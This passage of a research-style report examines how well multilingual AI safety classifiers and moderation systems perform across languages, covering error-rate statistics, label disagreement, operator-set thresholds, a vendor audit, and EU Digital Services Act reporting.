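| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1 |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4 |
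| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9 |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6 |
| Average | 23.9% | 1.9% | 86.1 |

The model's average F1 of 86.1 is about level with that of much larger competitors, yet it flags around two-thirds of harmless prompts in two of the language groups. These groups may also be narrower than their names suggest. The averages are consistent with the test being PolyGuardPrompts, in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If that was the test, the results don't measure performance on Tamil or Burmese.

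The text compares these figures with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, which matches the model's result on a separate set of English tests. The table, however, gives the English rate as 22.1%. If that figure is used, the rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts is about the same as for English ones, and the Indic rate is three times the English rate instead of sixteen times.

A higher threshold would reduce wrongful flags in the Indic group, but many more harmful prompts would be missed. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two error rates imply an AUC of about 0.78 for that group, against 0.99 for English. Raising the threshold until the Indic false-positive rate matched the English one would then cut recall from 94% to about 63%. Other evidence in the report also suggests that the problem lies in the model. The same two groups came last for a model five times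 the size, and they had relatively little harmful training data, so its developer recommends more data, especially harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

A figure reported as "recall" can be the same as accuracy. *IndicGuard* (2026) lists a recall of 0.8435 for Hindi prompts, identical to its accuracy, and the two match in the other languages as well. This happens when researchers calculate recall separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then average the results weighted by the number of prompts in each group. That average is the share of all prompts the model got right, so readers can't work out the miss rate from it.

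*The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) tests five safety classifiers in 18 languages and argues for reporting accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts separately. The two Granite Guardian models caught harmful prompts best, but they also flagged many safe ones. The difference between their accuracy on unsafe and safe prompts was especially wide in Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

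### How well anyone can measure a gap

Test results will show a gap between the best- and worst-served languages even when a safeguard works equally well in all of them. Suppose its true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and testers try 100 cases in each. By chance, some languages will show 6% and others 14%. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this and found an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst.

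A simple approximation gives the same answer:

expected gap ≈ c × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true error rate, n is the number of cases per language, and c depends on the number of languages. It is about 1.1 for two languages, 2.3 for five, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for twenty. With p at 10% and n at 100, the square root is 3 points, and 3.1 times that is about 9. Because of the square root, testers need four times as many cases to halve the gap that chance produces.

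A permutation test shows whether a measured gap is larger than chance would explain. Testers pool the results from all languages and shuffle them randomly among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same. Any gap in the shuffled results is due to chance. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in only 1% of shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

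The more familiar bootstrap doesn't work here. It draws new samples, with repeats, from each language's own results and uses the spread of the resulting gaps as a margin of error. But the best-to-worst gap can't be negative, and random differences always push it above zero. In the simulations, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points.

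Many HateCheck cases also come from the same sentence template with a different group's name filled in, so a system tends to get them all right or all wrong. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled whole templates rather than individual cases. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the cases were independent, so 140 cases measured the gap about as precisely as 50 independent cases would.

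The table gives the gaps they measured in percentage points, with the gap expected by chance in brackets.

| | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 (8.5) | 45.7 (19.7) |
| Classifier | 22.6 (10.1) | 35.7 (23.3) |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.9 (11.6), without Hindi | 57.1 (22.7) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 (11.6) | 68.6 (23.5) |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 (12.6) | 39.3 (12.7) |

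The two larger guard models' false-positive rates vary across languages no more than chance would produce, but the share of hate they miss varies widely, and by more than chance. They therefore meet the equal false-positive criterion but fail equal recall badly. Leaving out Hindi reduces the gap in missed hate to 54.9 points for the larger Qwen3Guard and 15.1 for PolyGuard, both still well above what chance would produce.

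These figures also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Sabadin and colleagues describe Arabic as the language that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects most, setting aside Hindi, where it misses even more. The under-protection is real. Arabic also has the highest false-positive rate, at 69%, but the rates differ across languages no more than we would expect by chance.

Testers need about 200 independent cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. They need about 800 to detect a 15% rate against 10%. These numbers apply to each comparison separately, so testing recall in each of OpenAI's thirteen moderation categories would take about 2,600 harmful messages per language just to find 10-point differences.

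Few test sets are that large. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, has between 39 (Nyanja) and 435 (Swahili) test entries per language, with fewer than 200 for four of them. Collecting real messages is also slow. The 20,000 random tweets per language in *HateDay* contained about 140 hateful ones on average, too few to reliably detect even a 10-point difference in recall.

### When people disagree about the labels

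All these error rates assume that the labels are right, but some of the French labels may be wrong. The native speakers who checked the French suite called 55% of its harmless contrast cases hateful, while the larger Qwen3Guard flagged only 30% of a sample of those cases. The native speakers' balanced accuracy of 0.70 implies that they recognised about 95% of the implicit hate, so they differed from the experts mostly by seeing hate where the experts saw none.

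Sabadin and colleagues call the French cases "contested". In French, most annotators disagreed with the experts on 21% of all cases, compared with under 5% in most languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* had examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to annotators not following the instructions.

If the annotators were careless, 0.70 is far too low a standard. Native speakers scored 0.85 or more in every other language, and all three guard models would fall short of 0.85 in French as well. If the disagreement is genuine, the false-positive rate in French depends on whose judgment counts, and an operator can't equalize it with other languages until someone decides that.

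Mislabelled cases can also create a gap between languages where none exists. Suppose a safeguard misses 3% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones in both of two languages. In the second language's test set, 7% of the messages labelled harmful are really harmless. The safeguard rightly passes nearly all of those, but each pass counts as a miss, so its measured miss rate in that language is

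0.93 × 3% + 0.07 × 97% = 9.6%.

This is a realistic amount of error. HaloGuard's developer reviewed 1,420 of its models' apparent mistakes in English and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were labelling errors, which corrected the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The reviewed prompts included "Write a plan for world domination", which a benchmark had labelled harmful. The developer was judging its own product by its own rules, so the true miss rate may well be higher. But Vajjala independently found harmless questions labelled harmful in several multilingual test sets, including "Who are the people getting married?"

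Careful annotators also disagree. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), Chinese annotators labelled about 63% of items as hate speech, while American annotators labelled 51% of the same items that way. Agreement was also modest within each country. In *AfriHate* (2025), agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 across African languages, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, though some of the higher scores may reflect how the researchers selected the tweets. Zhao and colleagues used AI models to label BABELSAFE and asked people to check a sample. People agreed with 88% of the labels on simple queries but only 73% of those on AI answers, so cases where the right label is unclear may explain part of BabelGuard's weaker performance on answers.

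Testers can reduce this problem by reporting error rates both for all cases and for only those on which most annotators agree. *Multilingual HateCheck* makes this easy by marking the disputed cases. However, the same filter has to apply to every language. The English suite had already dropped its disputed cases and the French suite had kept them, so some of the difference between English and French in these results comes from the tests.

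## Who sets the threshold when developers leave it to operators

Most companies that supply safeguards let operators set the final threshold. The company provides a score or a setting, and the operator, which may be a newspaper, game studio or refugee charity, decides when the safeguard acts. How fairly the safeguard treats each language then depends on what the operator knows about that language, which is often very little.

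### What developers hand over

OpenAI's moderation service gives operators a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes these scores as calibrated to the probability that a text breaks the relevant policy. It also reports that the new model beat the old one in 98% of the 40 languages tested, with a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu. But these gains are in how well the model ranks texts. An operator can't use them to work out what share of Telugu threats the model misses at a threshold of 0.5, or whether the scores are calibrated in Telugu.

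OpenAI has also given mixed advice about upgrades. Its forum announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, said thresholds set on an earlier model "should work very similarly" on later ones, but the current guide warns that they may need recalibration. The guide's advice is safer, since an upgrade could shift the scores in one language without changing the average score.

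Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Content Safety*, it returns a severity from 0 to 7, and the operator chooses the severity at which to act. Severity measures how bad the content is, not how likely it is to be harmful, so an operator can't infer a threshold from it. Microsoft trained and tested the models in eight languages, warns that quality may vary in others, and tells customers to do their own testing in every case. Customers can define their own categories of harm, but these currently work well only in English.

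Amazon Bedrock Guardrails sorts text into four levels of confidence (none, low, medium and high) for each of six categories, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The operator sets a filter strength for each category, and AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* notes that a stronger filter is more likely to catch harmful content. Four levels allow only three cut-offs, so the operator cannot set the right cut-off for Tamil if it lies inside "medium".

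| | What the operator gets | What the operator can set | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Flags and scores from 0 to 1 | Any threshold on the scores | Tested in 40 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity from 0 to 7 | The severity at which to act | Trained and tested in 8 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence in four levels | Filter strength per category | 3 or over 60, depending on the tier |
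| Guard models that apply a written policy | A verdict or grade | The wording of the policy | Varies by model |

When AWS introduced two tiers for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails in June 2025, the default tier covered only English, French and Spanish, according to its post *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The other tier covered more than 60 languages but was slightly slower. To use it, customers must opt in to cross-region inference, which lets AWS process their requests in other regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). An operator with Urdu-speaking users that kept the default therefore had a filter meant for three other languages.

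Even in the broader tier, AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists Arabic and Vietnamese as "Optimized and supported" but Amharic, Urdu and Welsh only as "Supported". An operator cannot tell from either label how many threats the filter misses in Amharic.

Software between the developer and the operator can add its own default threshold. Mozilla.ai's package any-guardrail lets operators run many safeguards through one interface. According to its page *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, the package rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if the text's highest category score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Because either condition is enough, an operator can use the threshold to make the safeguard stricter than OpenAI's own flags but never more lenient. For example, raising it to 0.9 would not release any Tamil messages that OpenAI had wrongly flagged.

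### Why leave the choice to operators?

Operators know things that developers don't, including how much harm each kind of mistake would do in their product. If the operator of a children's game considers one missed threat as bad as 50 wrongful flags, the cost-ratio rule says to flag a message when the probability that it is a threat reaches about 2%. For an archive of war testimony whose operator considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. Any single default would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

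They can also measure how common harm is on their own service. Suppose a developer calibrated its scores on data in which a share π₀ of messages were harmful, and the share on the operator's site is π₁. If harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same in both places, a score of s corresponds to odds of harm of

[s / (1 − s)] × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

With π₀ at 10%, a score of 0.5 means an 8% chance that a message is harmful on a site where 1% of messages are harmful, and a 2.6% chance where 0.3% are. Two such sites that both keep the default threshold of 0.5 therefore apply quite different standards of evidence. A single operator that keeps the default does the same across its languages if harmful messages are more common in some than in others.

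Some harms are recognisable only to people who know the setting. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* gives the example of a chatbot that tells a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. A general safeguard would not flag that advice, but it could expose the person to arrest or deportation. A refugee charity would know about this risk, which a developer writing one policy for everyone would probably miss.

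### The labelling bill

This local knowledge is useful only if the operator can also find out how the safeguard behaves in each language. Du and colleagues needed about 500 labelled questions per language to restore an accuracy target. An operator with 14 languages and 12 categories of harm that wanted 500 labels for each combination would need

500 × 14 × 12 = 84,000 labels.

Labeling takes 700 hours at 30 seconds a label, or 1,400 if two people check each one. The operator also has to find people who between them read all 14 languages and are willing to look at abuse.

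Judging 500 messages per language against all 12 categories would reach the same total with only 7,000 messages, but a random sample of 500 would contain so few harmful messages that most categories would have no examples. To find 100 examples of a harm that makes up 0.1% of messages, someone would have to read about 100,000 messages in each language. Searching for likely examples is faster, but the sample then no longer resembles ordinary traffic.

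An operator can reuse its labels after a model upgrade by running the same messages through the new version and setting new thresholds, adding labels for messages that are newly borderline. That makes a one-off labeling effort more worthwhile, but it's still far beyond what a forum with forty Somali-speaking members could manage.

Such a forum will probably keep the threshold that came with the product, which the developer most likely chose by looking at English. Perspective API's recommended threshold, for example, was far stricter on German tweets than on their English translations. When thousands of operators keep the same default, a harmless message blocked on one service will tend to be blocked on the others too, so switching services is unlikely to help its author.

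### An audit in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk

An outside audit can spare operators some of this work. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users. Sabadin founded its vendor, Tuteliq. The company's published model card covers a different version from the one customers use, and in it the company acknowledges that it has not quantified the false-positive rate on harmless text. Ukrainian was among 31 languages in beta.

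The test had 2,332 cases covering payment fraud, money-mule recruitment, social engineering, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. AI models wrote all the cases, about half of which were harmful. Most of the harmless cases, such as a bank's real fraud warning or a friendly bet, closely resembled harmful ones. Some of the text was in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

| | Cases | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
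|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% | 0.975 |
| Ukrainian | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% | 0.975 |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% | 0.988 |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0% | 0.998 |
| Ukrainian in Latin script | 83 | 97.6% | 0% | 0.998 |

The result for Surzhyk is encouraging, although 95 cases are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 7.6%. For the original Ukrainian cases, AUC matches that for English, but recall and the false-positive rate are both higher, as they would be with a slightly looser threshold. However, all seven wrongful flags came from 36 harmless cases made by minimally editing harmful ones, and the translated Ukrainian cases show no such increase. Those 36 cases may have kept too much of the original harm.

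A small difference in false positives matters when harm is rare. If 1% of messages were harmful, about 41% of English flags would be correct at the rates in the table, but only 18% of flags on original Ukrainian messages. Tuzhykov puts English precision at 18% to 36% for the three harm categories that had false positives. The other three had none, but their samples were so small that the true false-positive rate could be 3.2%, at which only about one flag in five would be correct. Ordinary traffic contains easier messages than this test, so most platforms should do better.

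For gambling harm, the service's risk score perfectly separated harmful from harmless English cases, but its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. An operator that set its own cut-off for the score could have caught every harmful case in this test without flagging any harmless ones.

The service also had new releases almost daily during the study. One release changed only the software around the model, yet on 443 cases sent in the same form, recall rose from 90.0% to 97.3% and the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 3.1%. Even with no new release, 3.2% of all cases got a different decision in at least one of three identical runs. A threshold that an operator tuned for Ukrainian could be out of date within days.

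The system's main weakness was reports by third parties, not language. It caught 63.6% of these reports, compared with 95.1% of messages from people doing harm, although Tuzhykov did not test the settings the vendor offers for third-party reports. Recall may also be lower on real messages, since it fell to 67.9% in a small English control written by a model from a different family. Tuzhykov was also the only person who reviewed the labels.

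The audit was not fully independent either. ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and funded it, and Tuteliq had engaged ImproveIT for that purpose. Tuteliq provided free access and corrected factual errors, but Tuzhykov reports that the company had no editorial control and did not pay him.

### When the policy is the threshold

Guard models that apply a written policy seem to offer operators the most control, because an operator can describe what it wants in plain words, in any language, without having to interpret a score. But the Mozilla.ai test shows that writing the same policy in a different language can change the model's verdict.

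In the test, three chatbots answered 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, each posed in English and in Farsi. Three guardrails then judged every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against its Farsi translation. Glider and FlowJudge graded on five-point scales, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano gave a pass or fail.

Changing the policy's language moved Glider's grade by at least two points for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on which chatbot wrote them. The same change reversed GPT-5-nano's verdict on 10% to 21% of answers. In one set of 30 English answers from Mistral Small, GPT-5-nano marked 11 as failing under the English policy and three under the Farsi one, while the human reviewer marked none as failing.

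FlowJudge looked far more consistent, with large changes in at most 3.3% of cases, but it gave nearly everything a high grade. The human reviewer rated Mistral Small's answers 4.10 in English and 3.55 in Farsi, whereas FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave them 4.20 and 4.65. It also reversed the human reviewer's ranking of the two languages for GPT-4o. A consistency check alone would have selected FlowJudge, even though it was the guardrail least sensitive to differences in quality.

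There is also no simple correction, because the Farsi policy lowered Glider's average grade in five of six comparisons and raised FlowJudge's in five of six. An operator that translates its policy for Farsi-speaking staff may make its safeguard stricter or looser without knowing which.

The test was small, and one of the study's authors supplied all the human grades. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so some of their changes could be random, while GPT-5-nano's discrepancy rates are averages over three runs. Not all the errors were about strictness. Glider sometimes invented names that weren't in the answer it was judging, and it did this more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

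### Meta's thresholds in Arabic and Hebrew

Meta builds its own safeguards and runs them on its own platforms, so it has the data and staff that most operators lack. Its record in Israel and the Palestinian territories shows that these resources don't guarantee equal treatment.

In a September 2022 report, BSR reviewed Meta's content moderation during the May 2021 violence. It found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content relative to the number of users and left up too much Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. It found no intent to discriminate, but it did find that the effects were biased.

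In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had changed its thresholds by region. Meta normally hid a comment when its systems were at least 80% certain it was hostile. It cut the threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. The newspaper also reported that Meta was not using its new Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly.

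Taken at face value, those percentages imply that Meta treated missing a hostile comment as a quarter as bad as wrongly hiding a harmless one at 80%, one and a half times as bad at 40%, and three times as bad at 25%. The weight on missed harm rose twelvefold. A war might justify that increase, and hiding a comment is milder than deleting it. But at 25%, three out of four comments hidden with scores right at the threshold would be harmless, and the share would be higher if the classifier overstated the risk in Palestinian Arabic.

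The same reasoning should have applied to incitement in Hebrew, which was also more dangerous in wartime, but Meta had no working Hebrew classifier and so no threshold to lower. Lowering thresholds in response to danger can therefore affect only languages in which a safeguard already works, or appears to.

### What European law makes public

Article 15(1)(e) of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language.

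The EU's reporting duties apply to services that moderate content, so a company that only sells them a safeguard does not have to report. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt. The template covers the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic or Ukrainian, and has no separate rows for dialects.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out that template. Platforms must report each classifier's accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". This wording makes little sense for recall, because a platform can't calculate the share of harmful posts it caught by looking only at posts it removed. False-positive and miss rates appear only as examples of other figures a platform may describe. Platforms must also describe the "parameters" of their automated tools, which could include thresholds, but a general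 description in words is enough.

The first reports in this format covered the second half of 2025 and came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, X for seven, and LinkedIn for 22, though the paper elsewhere describes LinkedIn's figures as being by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country is a poor substitute for language in a multilingual place like Belgium, and figures by country hide minority languages everywhere.

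The overall figures are hard to interpret even before anyone divides them by language. For each item that breaks the rules, a system misses 1 − R on average and wrongly removes R(1 − P)/P harmless ones, where R is recall and P is precision. If accuracy A describes the same content, then

1 − A = π[(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P],

and solving for π gives the share of the tested content that broke the rules. The last column below applies this to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

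| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook's system can be almost perfectly accurate and still miss almost half of the harmful content, because nearly everything on the platform is harmless. YouTube's accuracy is the same, to one decimal place, as it would be if its system removed nothing. X and TikTok seem to have tested their systems on content that mostly broke the rules, so their high recall can't be compared with Facebook's 52%. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of content, since 94% precision and 95% recall would require an accuracy of at least about 90%. Snapchat may have averaged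 results from several systems or countries, and other platforms may have done so too.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, proposed a way to estimate accuracy and argued that the law needed clarification. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at Canva, calls the information published so far under Article 15(1)(e) of the Act "essentially meaningless". Davy distinguishes counts of what a system did from measures that require people to judge whether it was right.

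Meta reported that its actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests more wrongful removals, but appeals can't be used to count them all because many people never appeal.

The Commission's template requires precision and recall, so Davy goes too far in suggesting that the rules require almost no measures of this second kind. But the template doesn't specify which content to test, who should label it, or how large each language's sample must be. Davy is more hopeful about the risk assessments that very large platforms must publish and the access to internal data that the Act gives approved researchers.

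### Ways to divide the work

Developers could start by publishing error curves for each language, showing recall at false-positive rates such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, with margins of error. Any operator could then apply the fairness criterion it preferred, or see that no threshold in Amharic was good enough. A developer has to do this work only once, whereas 1,000 operators collecting 84,000 labels each would produce 84 million labels, and much of that work would be duplicated.

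The main objection is that the curves would also show abusers which languages to use. Abusers can already find weak spots by trial and error, though, while a small charity can't. For the most dangerous harms, such as weapon instructions, a developer could share the curves privately with customers. The curves are based on the developer's test messages, so operators with unusual traffic would still need a sample of their own.

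Separate default thresholds for each language would help operators that never read the published curves, and may be the easiest improvement available. The developer would have to pick a criterion, and equal false-positive rates are the most practical one for a default because they don't depend on how common harm is on a particular site. The developer should state that choice openly and report the resulting recall in each language. The system still has to recognise the language, so messages whose language it can't identify need a default too. Products with only three cut-offs would need a finer scale.

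Shared calibration sets would spread the cost of labelling. Developers, platforms and public funders could pay native speakers to write and label messages once, and every operator could run them through the exact model version it uses. SITO's test sets, which are available on request, are a small precedent. They contain a marker string that helps reveal whether a developer has trained on them. Because developers could also train on a shared set, part of it should stay secret, and the rest will need regular replacement as slang and scams change.

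Tuzhykov could not release SITO's result for each case because the vendor treats its service's responses as confidential. Customers could ask for contracts that let them publish test results, give them notice before an upgrade, and let them keep using an older version for a while. Any-guardrail already lets operators pin OpenAI's model to a dated version. Tuzhykov recommends storing the version with every decision, which would at least let an operator trace a sudden rise in Ukrainian complaints to a particular release.

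Contracts can also put duties on operators, such as testing in a language before launching in it. This is reasonable for large platforms, but for small ones it may only shift the blame to them. A charity that can't find people to label Tigrinya messages will sign the contract anyway and use the default threshold. Microsoft's advice to "do your own testing" already has this weakness.

It is sensible to divide the work according to what each party can find out. Only the developer can see how its scores behave across hundreds of customers and languages, so it should measure how well they separate harmful from harmless content, correct scores that are shifted in some languages, and supply usable defaults. The operator should measure how common harm is on its own service, decide how serious each kind of mistake is, and maintain an effective appeals process. For many small languages, neither will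 have enough labeled examples at first. The developer should then mark the language as untested, and an operator that opens its service in that language anyway should have people who can read it.
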